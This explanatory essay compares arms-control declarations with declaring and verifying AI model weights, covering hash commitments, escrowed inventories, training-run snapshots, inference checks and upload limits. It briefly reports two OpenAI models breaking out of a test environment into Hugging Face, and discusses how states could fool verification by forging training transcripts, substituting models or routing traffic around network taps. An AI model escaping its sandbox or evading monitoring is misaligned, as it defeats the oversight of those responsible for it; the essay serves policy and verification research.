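After inspectors found the munitions, the ordinary procedure for declared weapons could begin. In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a newly discovered chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage facilities. In August inspectors confirmed that the inventories matched the new entries and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, reported this to the Security Council in September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). The bombs were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction was verified since 2014. The Executive Council had already restored Syria's rights in July.

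On 23 November a Syrian minister announced that a first chemical rocket had been destroyed, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), a report by Syria's state news agency. The next day, at the members' annual conference, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

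Progress so far is limited, because the munitions that Syria declared in June were empty and the outstanding issues also concern large quantities of chemical agent. France told the Security Council that month that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*.

The search is also expensive. By May 2026, members had given or pledged €64.3 million for the OPCW's missions in Syria. That is more than the €48 million they paid into its fund for destroying the declared chemicals in 2013 and 2014, though the €48 million excludes ships and other help that states supplied directly.

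### Why proving the list wrong was so much easier than completing it

One trace of undeclared nerve agent proved Syria's declaration wrong, but to correct it inspectors needed to know where to look. Suppose that three of 100 suspected sites hold weapons and inspectors visit 20 of them at random. They have about a 49% chance of finding at least one of the three, but less than a 1% chance of finding them all:

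(20 × 19 × 18) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.007

Inspectors in Syria did not choose sites at random, and nobody knows how many of the sites hold anything. The arithmetic still shows why a former officer who can name the right bunker, or a delivery record that gives an address, may help more than dozens of extra visits. Under Assad, the people who could have helped worked for the government that was hiding the weapons, and they had good reason to fear it. Some AI proposals therefore include interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

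Hawach argues that a change of government exposed the weapons after a decade of threats, sanctions and air strikes had failed to. The Libyan case supports his argument, since the new rulers reported the hidden shells within weeks of Gaddafi's death. Albania is weaker evidence, because its communist regime had fallen more than ten years before anyone declared the canisters. A new government that is willing to be honest may still not know what weapons it has inherited.

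These cases can't show how often declarations are incomplete. They became known because a government chose to report the missing weapons or help uncover them, so a government still hiding a stock would not be among them. No member has requested a challenge inspection, so there is also no example of one finding weapons that a hostile government had left out.

Even full co-operation may come too late to produce a complete declaration. Katoub has said he does not expect Syria's ever to be fully accurate, partly because of Israeli air strikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed what it described as his remaining chemical weapons capabilities, to keep them from extremists. A strike may destroy a hidden stock, but it can also destroy the labels, residues and papers that inspectors would have used to identify it.

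Former officials may also know of material that the new government has not found. Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, warned in Army Times that these officials could sell it to armed groups for profit. The weapons would then still exist, but the government trying to declare them would no longer hold them.

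## The first duties to declare AI models, and ways to check a declared model

None of the main American or European AI laws requires an AI developer to submit an inventory as detailed as a chemical weapons declaration. The closest was a short-lived American order that made companies report who held the weights of certain large models.

### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, instructed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (*EO 14110*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024, section 4.2). These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Companies had to report their training plans, safety test results, "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and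 how they protected those weights.

Until the department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would need about 116 days at full speed to reach the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

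The order was more specific about hardware than about models. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity, but section 4.2 did not mention how many copies of a model the holder had or where it kept them.

In January 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold or any large cluster it was acquiring, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, including some about who owned and possessed the weights, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

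Training runs and clusters triggered the questions, so a company that had only obtained a copy of someone else's model would have had nothing to report. The bureau could send back an incomplete answer, but the proposal did not provide for inspections to look for models a company had left out. The government did have the legal power to look for them, because the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the rule, allows it to inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony.

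The rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) reported. Later that month he ordered agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with his own AI policy, according to the Federal Register (2025). In June 2026 he signed an order under which companies could give the government access to powerful models a month before release, according to NAM's *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Officials can use early access to test models a company brings them, but they can't use it to find out what else the company holds.

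### European notifications and the state laws

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty, still in force, to declare general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These normally include any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Because developers plan their computing in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

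A notification mainly gives the estimated amount of computing and how the provider arrived at it, and does not list copies or storage sites. The Commission treats all the versions that a provider develops from one large initial training run as a single model, so one notification may cover many different sets of weights. This is a practical way to decide when an altered model becomes a new entry, but an inspector could not tell from the notification which files should exist. The duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which is probably the AI that an arms control treaty would most want to cover.

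If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Act lets the Commission designate the model on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

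The Commission's AI Office quickly began using these powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could reveal a model that nobody had notified. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

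In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Three American states have also passed laws on large AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a safety framework, report on new frontier models when they release them, and report serious incidents. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register, publish frameworks and report incidents. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, imposes similar duties and requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

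None of these state duties requires a company to list all the models it holds. The California summaries cover unreleased models, but they describe risks and do not list files. New York registers developers rather than their models. The Illinois auditors might come across an unreported model in a company's records, but their job is to check that the company follows its safety rules, not to search for hidden weights.

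### Fixing a declared model with a hash

Suppose a company declares a model in March and inspectors examine it in September. A hash commitment can let the inspectors confirm that it is still the same model without the company handing over the weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same SHA-256 string. A model with a trillion weights might fill two terabytes, but its SHA-256 hash would still be 64 characters long.

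In March the company computes a hash of its weights and gives it to the inspectors. In September it loads the weights onto a computer that both sides trust, which computes the hash again and displays only the result. If the two hashes match, the company has presented the same file that it committed to in March, and the inspectors have not seen the weights.

A match does not show that the company described the file honestly. The company could have committed to a weak model in March and claimed that this was its most powerful one, so inspectors would also need to test what the model can do. The method requires an exact copy, because changing even one weight changes the hash.

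Declarations need an extra precaution because their entries are short and easy to guess. An inspector who suspected that an entry read "Site 12: no models" could hash that sentence and check whether the result matched the company's hash. The company therefore adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it, and reveals the number only when it opens the entry.

### An inventory that a state opens entry by entry

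Researchers in nuclear arms control have proposed using hashes to commit a state to an entire inventory. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggested this for warheads because most states were reluctant to declare their stocks. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose bombing targets if talks failed. Under the escrow, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

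For example, if a list has four entries, A, B, C and D, the state first hashes each entry. It then joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same for C and D. Finally, it joins the two new hashes and hashes them to get a single string, called the root, which it publishes.

To open entry D, the state hands over D itself, the hash of C, and the combined hash of A and B. Inspectors hash D, combine it with the hash of C, and combine the result with the hash of A and B. If the final result matches the published root, D was on the original list. If the state had altered D after publishing the root, the result would not match. The inspectors learn nothing about the contents of the other three entries.

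In the North Korean design, each entry corresponds to a point on a map grid. The grid lines are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, which gives 151,200 points across the country. Only about 100 to 200 entries would contain a site, and the rest commit the state to having nothing at those points. To open an entry, the state would supply 18 other hashes, which take up less than 600 bytes.

The entries would also have layers, so North Korea could first reveal that a site was a weapons store and wait until shortly before an inspection to reveal how many warheads were there. Each entry would include a random number from the other side, to prove that North Korea had made the commitment after receiving that number and had not reused an old commitment.

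The empty entries help check whether the declaration is complete. If the United States saw a suspicious building in satellite images, it could send the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that point. If the entry listed a site, inspectors could visit it in the normal order. If the entry was empty, a special inspection would have to establish whether anything prohibited was happening there, and North Korea could not claim that it had already declared the site.

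Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would encourage North Korea to make a complete list. The strength of the incentive depends on what the other side already knows. Suppose a state has 150 sites and leaves ten off its list, while its rival secretly knows about 30 of the 150. If those 30 were a random selection, the chance that they included at least one omitted site would be about 90%. In practice the chance would be lower, because the state would omit the sites it believed it had hidden best. The escrow prevents the state from changing its list after learning what its rival knows, but the rival still has to gather that knowledge independently.

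The same design would work for a list of AI models. A company could create an entry for every data centre and office where it stores files, including those where it says it has no regulated models. The first layer of an entry might give only the number of models at the site. Deeper layers could give each model's name and hash, the number of copies, the machines that store them, and the people with access. The inspectorate would hold only the root at first, so a spy who broke into its records could not use them to identify people to bribe. The company could then reveal the entries for a few sites at a time, as inspectors prepared to visit them.

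Inspectors who found an unfamiliar model on a server could also send its hash to the company and ask for proof that the file was or was not on the list. Philippe and colleagues point to other cryptographic structures that can prove an item is not on the list without storing an entry for every possible hash, which would be impossible.

Suppose the company has five models but lists only four. The root is valid, all four entries open correctly, and all four files match their hashes, because none of the calculations involves the fifth model. The company could not later add that model to the original list, so inspectors could prove the omission, but only if they found the model first. An escrow would have stopped Syria from rewriting its 2013 declaration, but Syria could still have left out the same weapons.

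More recent nuclear proposals have the same limit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that adds zero-knowledge proofs to cryptographic commitments. These proofs show that data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. An AI company might use one to show that its committed list contained no more than 20 copies of a model, without saying where they were, but the proof would count only the copies on the list.

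UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a way to check a declaration against outside evidence. A state would commit to a limited number of missiles in silos, a public source of random numbers would select silos, and satellites would look at the selected silos that the state had declared empty. This can test the state's total because everyone can see how many silos there are. There is no similar public count of the places where someone could keep a copy of an AI model.

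### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

A hash identifies a declared file but does not show how the company made it. Inspectors would need to know this if a treaty limited the computing used in a training run or prohibited training on certain kinds of data. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early and detailed method for checking such rules.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip used in training holds part of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software would pause at random moments, save a snapshot of that part and record its hash. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next snapshot was due could briefly load harmless weights. The developer would also keep a training transcript containing the training data in the order used, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals.

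Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the recorded hashes and ask for the transcript behind each one. Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so they would repeat only some short segments. For each segment, they would start from one saved set of weights, train on the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the next saved set. An exact match is unlikely because small hardware variations make two runs drift apart even when they start from the same weights and use the same data.

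The inspectors would not need to examine every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and uses 4,030 of them for a year on a prohibited run. A randomly chosen chip has about a 4% chance of having taken part. If chips record a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has a 95% chance of holding one from the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence, and 60 inspections spread over the year give:

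1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.90

As with the sampling of plutonium cans, this works only if the inspectors have a complete list, so Shavit's plan also called for a register of chip owners. He estimated that about 232 inspectors could have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. His estimate assumed ten million chips worldwide, and more chips would require more inspections. For comparison, the IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

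The transcripts were harder to trust. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 100, inspectors who repeat 20 segments have about an 88% chance of picking at least one fake. If the developer needs to fake only ten, the chance falls to 18%. Researchers had already shown how to make false transcripts that passed an earlier version of the test, which was meant to stop outsiders from claiming someone else's model. A dishonest developer would have the real transcript to work from, and a government might be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training.

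Shavit suggested making developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they could not yet know which weights the chips would record. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because much of the data is generated during training. Developers of leading models now use reinforcement learning extensively, so the problem matters more than it did in 2023.

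He acknowledged that his system did not cover the copying or use of a prohibited model once someone had trained it. Others could copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips. He thought policing this through hardware would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable.

Later work also proposed repeating part of a computation, but relied less on the chip's own reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, three of them technical. The first technical layer uses security features inside the chips. The second uses network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. The third uses sensors such as power meters, along with repeated computations, to check whether the declared work accounts for all the activity. Inspectors could add some of these devices to existing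 data centres, whereas Shavit's snapshots required chips with suitable security features.

The other three layers are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. They need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff for loyalty. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such a system, but they expect that determined cheats could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. One problem they list as unsolved is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial repeat of training.

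### Confirming which model a data centre is running

A company might submit one model to inspectors and use another to answer its customers. To detect this, inspectors could combine a network tap with the kind of trusted cluster that Shavit proposed, a small group of chips that both sides have checked and disconnected from the internet. The tap would record a random sample of requests and answers. The company would load the declared weights onto the cluster, which would check their hash, rerun the recorded requests and compare the answers. Inspectors would see only whether the test had passed, so the company would not have to reveal the weights or its customers' messages.

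The comparison is complicated because the same model can answer the same request differently. Most services choose each word partly at random. The cluster can repeat those choices if the data centre records the starting number, or seed, of its random number generator. Rounding is harder to control. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding 1,000 and 4 first gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences that result can occasionally change the next word, after which every later word may differ too.

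The cluster can avoid this build-up by checking one word at a time. It takes the recorded answer up to a given word, calculates what the declared model would choose next, and compares that with the next recorded word. It repeats this for each word, always working from the recorded text. A few mismatches are normal, so inspectors have to set a limit on how many to allow.

Suppose an honest data centre produces mismatches on 2% of words and a substitute model on 10%. In an answer of 300 words, inspectors would expect about six mismatches from the declared model and 30 from the substitute. If they raise an alarm at 15 or more, they will wrongly flag the honest data centre in about one test in a thousand, and miss the substitute about as rarely. If inspectors tested every answer from a data centre that handles millions of requests, they would still get many false alarms, so they would need to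 test a sample and repeat the check before accusing anyone.

Experiments have been successful at detecting simple substitutions. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues tested a way to detect a provider that had rounded its model's weights to four bits each, a common way to save money. Using the same seed and about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), their test distinguished an honest answer from the rounded model's more than 99.9% of the time when given one of each. When the provider also supplied a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough.

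Outsiders can run a weaker test without the provider's help if they have the original weights. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from commercial services with answers from Meta's released Llama models. Answers from 11 of the 31 services differed statistically from those of the released weights. With about ten answers per question, the test detected altered models in a median of 77% of cases. The differences show that some services were not running the model exactly as released, but they don't prove bad intent, since a provider may have compressed the model or made a software error.

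A government trying to deceive inspectors would probably choose a subtler substitute than a compressed model. It could retrain the declared model slightly, so that it behaved differently on only one request in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The government could also route its secret requests around the tap, or run the declared model on some chips and a different one on the rest. Inspectors would therefore have to account for all the data centre's computing time as well as check the sampled answers.

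The equipment is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues write that someone still has to design or build suitable network taps, tamper-proof enclosures and clusters that rival states could jointly secure. Chips could instead sign a statement of which software and weights they had loaded, and the group thinks this might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. However, Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat such protections. Inspectors might find the damage afterwards, but only by examining the chip in person.

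All these methods test whether a declaration is correct, because each starts from something the company has presented, whether a file, a list, a training run or a data centre. Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared activity as a separate task and limit it to operations that use thousands of AI chips for months. That search would not cover a spare copy of a model on a disconnected drive, because storing it uses no AI chips.

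## Why the completeness of a list of model weights is so hard to check

If a company leaves a copy of an AI model on a disconnected drive out of its declaration, its list is incomplete, as Libya's was when it left out its filled chemical shells. Inspectors looking for undeclared uranium and nerve agent had clues such as radiation, chemical residue, gaps in the accounts and buildings visible in satellite images. A stored copy of a model's weights leaves almost none of these clues.

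### Copying leaves no shortfall

A theft of plutonium can show up in the material balance because it leaves less in the plant, but copying a model's weights leaves the original files unchanged. If a company holds four copies of a model and an employee makes a fifth, an inspector who counts the original four and checks their hashes will find nothing wrong.

Copying a model takes a drive and a little time. At one gigabyte a second, a two-terabyte file copies in about 33 minutes. Making more plutonium, by contrast, takes uranium, a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and making sarin takes ingredients whose sale another country may have recorded.

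Computers can log each time somebody reads a file, and a company can restrict who may do so. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced in 2025 that it had more than 100 security controls for protecting weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. Such measures help against theft, but they are weaker evidence in a treaty because the company or government that declares the model also runs the computers that keep the log. Reading the weights is also routine. A data centre copies them from storage to its chips whenever it starts a server, so one more reading would not stand out as an unexplained shipment of plutonium would.

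For the same reason, inspectors could not make up for a gap in monitoring by recounting the copies. IAEA inspectors who found all of Iran's missing uranium would know that none of that stock was hidden elsewhere. But if inspectors lost access to a data centre for a day and then found every declared copy in place, they could not tell whether someone had made another copy while they were away.

### Size, traces and quantity

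A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, fills two terabytes, and Baker and colleagues price a drive of that capacity at $90. A chemical arsenal is far bulkier, and Syria's 1,308 tonnes had to be carried away by ship. Nuclear material is much more compact. Plutonium is so dense that 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity, would form a ball only about 9 cm across. A state could hide that in a cupboard, but it would first need a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are much easier to find.

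Plutonium also gives off neutrons and gamma rays. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used this radiation under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles. The banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting dangerous behaviour in advance. Detecting a stored model is no easier, because a drive that holds one weighs the same as a drive full of other files.

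Sarin and enriched uranium leave residue that inspectors can find years later, but a drive holding model weights leaves none when someone carries it out of a room. The computer that wrote the weights to the drive may have a record of the copy, but inspectors would have to find that computer, and its owner may have wiped it. Even an inspector holding the right drive may not recognise the weights, because an encrypted file looks like random numbers to anyone without the key.

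A state can't build a bomb with one kilogram of hidden plutonium, so the IAEA can set its detection goals around 8 kg and tolerate smaller discrepancies. But one copy of a model has all the abilities of the original, and its holder can make a thousand more from it, so inspectors would have to be able to detect a single copy.

A hidden copy matters less if the treaty permits some copies than if it requires deletion. If a company may keep 20 monitored copies, a hidden 21st gives it no new ability except to run the model unmonitored.

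### The odds of a random search

Imagine that inspectors visit 5% of all the possible sites in a country, chosen at random, and always find whatever is there. A chemical weapons programme spread over 26 sites, the number Syria first declared, would escape only if they missed every one. The chance that they reach at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.74

A single drive is at only one site, so inspectors who visit 5% of the sites have a 5% chance of finding it. To raise that chance to 74%, they would have to visit 74% of the sites.

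Inspectors would also have many more possible sites to check. Nerve agent needs secure storage and specialised equipment, so inspectors might list 1,000 plausible buildings and visit 50. A drive holding model weights could be in any building. In a country with ten million buildings, the same 5% sample would mean 500,000 visits, which would take more than 160 years at the IAEA's recent pace of nearly 3,000 field verifications a year.

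A successful visit would also achieve less for model weights than for chemical weapons. Inspectors who discover one of the 26 chemical sites can question its staff, look for delivery papers that lead to the others, and reduce the arsenal by destroying what they find. If a holder has hidden ten copies of a model at ten sites, inspectors who visit 5% of sites have about a 40% chance of finding at least one copy, but only about a one in ten trillion chance (0.05¹⁰) of finding all ten. Even if they found nine, the holder could replace them all by copying the tenth, and the inspectors could not tell from the nine that a tenth existed.

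Real inspectors don't search at random, and a tip from an insider would help them far more than extra visits, as it did in Syria. But a tip is less likely for a hidden copy of a model, because one person can make and keep it, while a weapons programme with 26 sites needs many people to run it.

### Deleting a declared model

If a treaty required holders to destroy a prohibited model, inspectors could thoroughly verify the destruction of each declared copy. They would first check the file's hash to make sure the holder was not deleting a dummy. The holder could then shred or overwrite the drive in front of them. To check an overwritten drive, inspectors could fill it with random numbers they had brought with them and read the numbers back. If a two-terabyte drive returns two terabytes of those numbers, it has no room left for the weights, except in the spare capacity that most drives have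 and users can't see. Shredding is therefore more certain.

Verifying that a drive was shredded establishes only what happened to that drive. Unlike burning a tonne of sarin, which destroys that sarin for good, shredding a drive leaves every other copy of the model weights intact. The holder could also train a similar model from the same data and code, but would have to pay for the training again.

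*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar limit in a proposal to attach secure devices to AI chips to verify how owners use the chips. If the devices account for nearly all the significant work in a data centre, inspectors can rule out a large prohibited task there, but they learn nothing about data centres without the devices.

Governments have already had this problem with nuclear documents. In 2007, under IAEA supervision, Switzerland shredded bomb and centrifuge designs it had seized from a family of engineers linked to Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network. About a year later, copies of some of the designs turned up in the Swiss federal prosecutors' archive. The government had overlooked its own duplicates, and it could not know how many other copies the network had passed on before the seizure.

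### Watching the exits

Inspectors might try to stop copies from leaving a known place instead of searching for them everywhere. The INF Treaty provides a precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A missile can leave a factory only on a large vehicle, so the inspectors did not need to worry about what workers carried home.

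Data leaves a data centre mainly through its network connection, so the equivalent of watching the gate is to limit how much data may go out. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever the method.

An upload limit still has to let the model's answers reach customers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* predicts that the servers running a developer's most powerful model will send out, over the model's lifetime, at most a few orders of magnitude more data than the model's size. A limit loose enough for customers could therefore let a thief copy out the whole model eventually. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same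 size, so a limit on its own would delay a thief by only about a day. A reader replied that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. If the thief could use only 1% of the connection without being noticed, the theft would take 100 days.

Compression allows a tighter limit, because text compresses much better than weights. Rinberg and colleagues shrank text from chatbot conversations to about 9% of its original size by using language models adapted to the topic of each conversation. If the company cut its limit to match, a thief using 1% of the connection would need about three years to take a terabyte. The researchers also tried a very strict limit, under which a strong model could send out only ten yes-or-no answers to questions from a weaker model outside. Depending on the test, the weaker model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had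 got wrong and the strong model had got right. On the easier tests, much of the gain came from the weaker model rechecking its own work.

Companies have begun to use these limits. Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits in 2025, as part of controls aimed mainly at skilled thieves without state backing. It expected the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

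*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes much stricter rules, meant to withstand governments that could spend up to $1 billion and assign the equivalent of 1,000 experts to a theft. The draft would keep the weights in isolated computer networks, each inside a single building, with hardware that limits how much data can leave even if an intruder has taken over the software. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives under physical protection. The design assumes that a model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the network. According to the draft, developers would need other controls if the model were not much larger.

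These measures protect an owner from thieves, but a treaty would also have to guard against cheating by the owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that keeping weights inside a particular data centre could help account for every copy of a model, if other countries could verify the security and it held against insiders. At Votkinsk, the other side's inspectors watched the gate. A similar arrangement for AI would need foreign inspectors, or equipment that both sides trusted, at every network connection. It would also need searches of everyone leaving the building, because a drive, unlike a missile, can be carried out by hand. Even then, the limit would provide no evidence about copies that had left before it was installed.

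### When a changed model is still the same model

Inspectors also need to know which files belong on the list. Chemical and nuclear treaties define the items they cover by properties that a laboratory can measure. Uranium's enrichment is one such property, and diluting the uranium doesn't change the amount of uranium-235. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers a family of sarin-like agents in a single entry, so a chemist can't avoid the list by slightly altering the molecule.

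A model's weights can change a great deal without the model losing its abilities. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, can slightly alter every weight. Storing each weight in four bits instead of 16 shrinks a two-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes, often with only a modest loss of quality. Either change gives the file a different hash, so inspectors could not recognise an altered copy by its hash alone.

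Imitations are harder to classify. In a method called distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six China-based firms of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distilled model can differ from the original in size and structure and contain none of its weights. A complete list of the original's copies would not include the distilled model, even though it might have many of the abilities that led governments to regulate the original.

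A treaty could cover fine-tuned and compressed versions by regulating a model together with its descendants. Scher and Thiergart suggest that developers keep a cryptographically secured record of changes to their models, similar to a software version history. A developer could then prove that one model is a slightly altered form of another. This would also help with safety testing, because developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. But the record would cover only the versions the developer entered.

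Inspectors could also compare weights to test whether one model descends from another. Training usually starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes the finished weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights stay close to its parent's. In a sample of a million weights, two models that started from different random numbers would normally have a correlation within about 0.002 of zero, while a parent and its fine-tuned descendant would normally have one close to 1. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University applied more careful tests of this kind to 21 openly released models and correctly identified every related pair. An owner can disguise a descendant by rearranging its weights, so the researchers also developed a test that compares the models' internal calculations, which still worked against the disguises they tried.

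If inspectors can't get the weights, they can compare how two models answer unusual questions. This is weaker evidence than a weight comparison, since models trained on similar text often give similar answers. But a weight comparison would not link a distilled model to its source, because the distilled model has its own weights. All of these tests also require a suspect model, so they could help inspectors identify a file on a drive only after they had found the drive.

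### Copies the owner does not know of

An honest company could declare every copy it knows of and still submit an incomplete list, because it may never find out that its weights were stolen. Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, whereas copying weights leaves the owner's files intact. RAND, an American research institute, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that if AI improved rapidly, companies would need to start investing immediately to protect weights adequately.

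A 2026 incident at Anthropic gives an idea of how long a breach can go unnoticed. A few contractors at outside firms exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic found out from an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights, but if someone had and no tip had arrived, Anthropic might have gone on declaring only its own copies in good faith.

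A treaty could require anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights to declare it, including a government whose spies stole it. That government would have to admit the theft to comply.

Openly released models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are a harder case. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced this practice. A developer can take the file off its website but can't recall copies already downloaded. Download records might show how many people obtained the weights directly, but any of them could have passed the file on, so a government could not produce a complete list of who has it. The government could still ban companies from offering such a model as a public service, but enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching private individuals' computers.

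### Is this only a difference of degree?

Someone could object that none of this is unique to AI. Arms control has always dealt with things that are small and easy to hide. A warhead fits in a truck, a bomb design in a folder, and a deadly virus in a vial. Nuclear inspectors settle for credible assurance that a list is complete, and on this view AI inspectors could do the same.

The objection is right about most of these properties individually. Viruses come closest to having all of them, because anyone with a sample can grow more without using up the original. After vaccination wiped out smallpox in the 1970s, the World Health Organization asked laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. Eventually only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to have any. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at a government research campus near Washington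 found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s. The Soviet Union had also secretly developed smallpox as a weapon.

Comparing model weights with biological samples and bomb designs does not make AI declarations look more promising. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no inspectorate to check what samples its members hold. Nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium, but they don't require a list of every copy of a bomb design. Weights may differ from other controlled items only in degree, but they most resemble these two, for which governments have not managed to create a verified stockpile list.

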